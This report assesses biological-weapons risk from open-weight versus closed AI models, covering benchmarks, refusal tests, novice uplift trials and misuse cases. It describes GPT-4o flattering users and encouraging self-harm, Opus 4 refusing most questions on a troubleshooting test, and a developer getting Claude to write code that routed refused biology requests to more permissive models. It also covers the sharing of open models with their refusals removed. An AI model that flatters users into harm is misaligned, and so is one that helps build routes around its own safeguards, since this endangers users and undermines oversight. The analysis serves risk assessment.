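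OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's four tests, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, so the results suggested that gpt-oss was below it too.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models Wallace and colleagues tested, and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. But when they tested gpt-oss without the extra training or the browser, some other open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. OpenAI concluded from these results that gpt-oss added little to existing risk. The researchers hadn't retrained the rival models, which an attacker could also have improved, so the comparison probably overstates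 what gpt-oss added.

To limit what gpt-oss knew about biology, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in its training. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets.

Newer models have made the comparison with o3 out of date. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly more than GPT-5 did in August 2025. The margins of error overlap and the index isn't specific to biology, but the best open models have probably passed o3, which OpenAI used as a reassuring upper limit. OpenAI had already begun treating a more capable product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned that open releases could reach that level in small steps.

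The open model that Adler feared, one as capable as Claude Opus 4, may have arrived even sooner. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed Opus 4 on Epoch's index in July 2025, by 145.8 points to 143.4, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4. It is hard to tell whether Qwen3 also passed Opus 4 in biology, because Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the HPCT and over half of the MBCT when SecureBio tested it.

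### Scores above human experts

Every open model in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the HPCT. The lowest-scoring model got 48.3%, while the experts got 31% on questions chosen to suit their own fields. A freely available model can therefore explain what went wrong in a written laboratory problem more often than a typical specialist can, which could matter a great deal to someone who has no specialist to ask.

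Even with the materials and some laboratory skill, a person has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately before a model can help. A model can also outscore experts on these tests and still be wrong often enough to ruin a long project, because errors accumulate. If a project had ten steps and the model's advice were right 60% of the time at each, all ten would be right only about 0.6% of the time. This isn't an estimate for any real project, because most steps are easier than these test questions and people can try again after a failure.

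In 2025, models seem to have given novices worse advice than their benchmark scores suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed conversations from a laboratory trial in which novices used models from that year. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, even though o3 had already outscored most virologists on the VCT. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the result is partly out of date.

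In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher said that the team had checked AI-generated protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that the models' abilities carried over to lab work. If trained scientists did the checking, this shows that the instructions were sound but not that a beginner could follow them.

Whether a model counts as better than experts also depends on the test. Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but scored below it at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Finding mistakes is probably closer to what a struggling beginner needs help with.

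Once every model scores above the experts, the expert score no longer helps to tell models apart. On the 100-question HPCT, the top five open models were within one percentage point of each other, a difference of a single question. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls measuring AI that exceeds all human experts one of the field's pressing and neglected problems. Models with equal scores may also differ in how much they help users, and even high-scoring models may not help much. In Reflection's small trial with novices, most participants' plans scored zero, although both models they used had beaten the expert references on all four tests.

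## Safeguard tests, trials with novices and reported misuse

Researchers have tested whether models will answer dangerous questions and whether novices could use the answers. A model's score on a knowledge test doesn't show either. There is much less evidence on what users do after they are blocked.

### Refusal rates on BioTIER

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones. Reflection ran it on 13 open models for the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A model should refuse 398 of the test's 542 prompts, of which 249 are about catastrophic harm and 149 are about legitimate research that someone could exploit. It should answer the other 144, some of which are safe questions on sensitive topics. Any reply that addresses a dangerous request counts as a failure to refuse, even if the science is wrong, so the test doesn't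 measure how useful the replies are.

SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release.

| Model | High-risk requests refused | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Best models SecureBio has tested | over 90% | – |
| Muse Glimmer (open) | 77.1% | at least 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 66% | 99% |
| Beam (open) | 64.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 61.3% | at least 97.7% |
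| Ten other open models | 35.9% or less | at least 97.7% |

Three open models refuse about as often as a closed flagship model, or more often. The other ten refuse less often, and they include Kimi K3, which had the best score of any open model on two of SecureBio's knowledge tests. An attacker who wants a capable and compliant model may therefore not need to modify it.

Similar scores don't mean similar protection, because people can remove an open model's refusals and share the altered copy. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. The 61.3% for gpt-oss applies only to the model as OpenAI released it. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol can't alter it, but they can try jailbreaks. BioTIER doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts over several messages, because each test is a single request and reply.

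The developer of a closed model can also improve the model's safeguards after release. The models that refuse over 90% of high-risk requests combine trained refusals with filters around the model. A risk report from Anthropic lists further layers, including later review of traffic, access controls, threat investigations and rapid response to new attacks. If these fail, the company can withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside tests found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

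### Filtering the training data

Developers could protect open models more durably by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) covered the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained versions of an open model after removing stand-ins for dangerous content, such as material related to bioweapons, from the data. These versions were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks.

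The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material from 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra training text. But they had only about 7 billion parameters, compared with about 500 billion for Beam, and the extra training probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars in computing. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so the protection might be weaker in them, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

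Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, which had little effect. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish enough about their filters to compare them. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last longer than filtering out a niche topic.

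That is awkward for biology because a broad filter would make the model less useful to students and scientists, who are among the people open release is supposed to help. A narrow filter would not remove the everyday laboratory knowledge in which open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. A filtered model with web access could also look up some of the information removed from its training data.

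Reflection has not yet tried this for biology, as far as its report shows. It says it removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, and that it is leaving filters for specific dangers until future models. Even if every developer filtered its training data from now on, attackers could keep using the unfiltered models already released.

### The Beam trial

Reflection also ran a small trial to test whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3 already could. An outside company recruited 20 people without a science or technical background, none educated beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except the model. They did no laboratory work. An expert graded each plan on 14 elements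 that a workable plan needs and on how far it got through the required sequence.

The mean score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, presumably out of 100. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. It still wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

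The trial can't support that conclusion, because Reflection had no group without AI. The person who reached 56 may have gained a great deal from Kimi K3 if novices with a search engine would also have scored zero, or nothing if that person would have done well anyway. The trial also had no group using a closed model, so it can't show how much help a classifier blocks.

Ten people per model are also too few to rule out occasional successes, which are the main worry with weapons that could kill thousands. If one novice in ten could produce a good plan with a given model, there would be about a 35% chance that a group of ten included none who could.

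Even the difference between the two models is hard to interpret. Beam refused far more often than Kimi K3 on BioTIER, and Reflection does not mention removing refusals for the trial. Beam's users may have scored low because it refused their requests, but an attacker could use a copy altered to remove refusals. The trial weakly supports a narrower claim, that Beam as released adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers novices.

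### Trials with an internet-only group

More informative trials give all participants the internet and only some of them a model. Anthropic ran several of these on planning, and the results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and that biodefense experts graded the plans. The participants with a model used a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

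People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. An experiment in 2023, by contrast, had found no significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic called the new safeguards precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people who have a basic scientific education.

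In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them as well as they could, or were rejecting good answers.

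Experts may gain too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 2026 trial of 33 people in which biologists with doctorate-level training averaged 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic scenario when they had a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. But in a 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists who used models to predict the effects of an unfamiliar kind of organism did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because false answers misled them. The difference could have been due to chance.

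Laboratory trials have found much less uplift. Anthropic's 2024 pilot, with eight people and basic procedures, found none. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which led Anthropic to suspect that hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than many believe. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

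The largest of these laboratory trials, Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without mid-2025 models on tasks that resemble the steps of genetic work with viruses. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of success. Models helped most clearly with cell culture, which means growing living cells outside the body.

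This is good evidence that 2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about today's models, which give more accurate advice. There seem to be no laboratory trials with experienced scientists, even though they would need the least help to become dangerous.

Critics could fairly say that classifiers have so far guarded against help that works mainly in theory. But none of these trials compared novices using a closed model with novices using an open one, so they can't show how much a blocked attacker loses by switching. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, comes closest to that comparison. It reports accurate guidance on a sensitive virology procedure from Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B and from two closed models, all from 2024. However, the researchers judged the answers themselves and did not test whether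 a novice could follow them.

### What blocked users of Claude did

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the best public evidence on switching. It describes five cases of research with Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, several of them in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

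In one case, blocking requests did lead a developer to send them to other models. In May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked the classifiers and had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. An automated test checked that forbidden requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

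Switching models took the scientists on that platform no effort, and some may not have noticed it. This supports the critics' premise that blocked users go elsewhere, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the permissive models were open-weight. If they were closed, another company's safeguards were weaker, and common standards for closed models could narrow that gap.

Another researcher seems to have stayed with Claude. This person spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Open models available by then, such as Kimi K2.6, were probably more capable than either. If the researcher used only Claude, the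 classifiers blocked help that was available for free elsewhere. Anthropic could not see whether the researcher also used another model.

Classifiers did little in the other three cases. Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two researchers used Claude in projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and the toxin research could also lead to new painkillers. So although closed models still lead in rare expertise, classifiers don't reliably keep that expertise from trained scientists. Anthropic has since put broader restrictions on its newest models and argues that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to verified users.

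Because Anthropic could monitor its models in these cases, it was able to ban the users, work with partners to take down relay networks, and warn governments and other AI companies. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. No developer could do such a review for a model that people run on their own computers. Monitoring of closed models still has gaps. The platform in the chikungunya case hid its customers' requests by using a service that kept no data, and Anthropic's bans held for only a few days.

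### From closed models to open ones

Closed models may also be making open ones better. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba between May and July 2026. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology, and it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology can't prevent this, because most of the requests are about other subjects. If Anthropic is right, selling access to a closed model shortens the time during which its classifiers restrict abilities that open models lack.

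Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. Someone who left Claude for Moonshot's own service could therefore have had their requests sent back to Claude and its classifiers. Running a downloaded copy of Kimi would avoid that.

### Misuse that nobody records

There is no comparable record for downloaded models. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the companies behind open-weight models have no idea how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, raises the same concern in its headline. Georgetown University's CSET explains that asking users to report on themselves won't solve the problem because malicious users will not be open about what they do.

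Researchers can detect some use of open models from outside. In January 2026, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens) reported that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, hundreds of them with guardrails removed. The researchers were worried about spam, fraud and disinformation, and their count provides little evidence about biological misuse. A scan of internet servers would also miss a model on a private network. Anthropic learned that a Chinese defense researcher was running one such model while developing electronic warfare software, but only because the researcher was also using Claude.

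Company reports therefore can't show how many people switch to open models. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 people, and 90 of them download an open model while ten keep trying to get past the block. The company would see ten persistent users, just as it would if the other 90 had given up.

There is also no known attack to learn from. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as a future event. If one happened, investigators might find the model on a seized computer, and that would be better evidence of which models attackers choose than anything a developer can see on its own servers.
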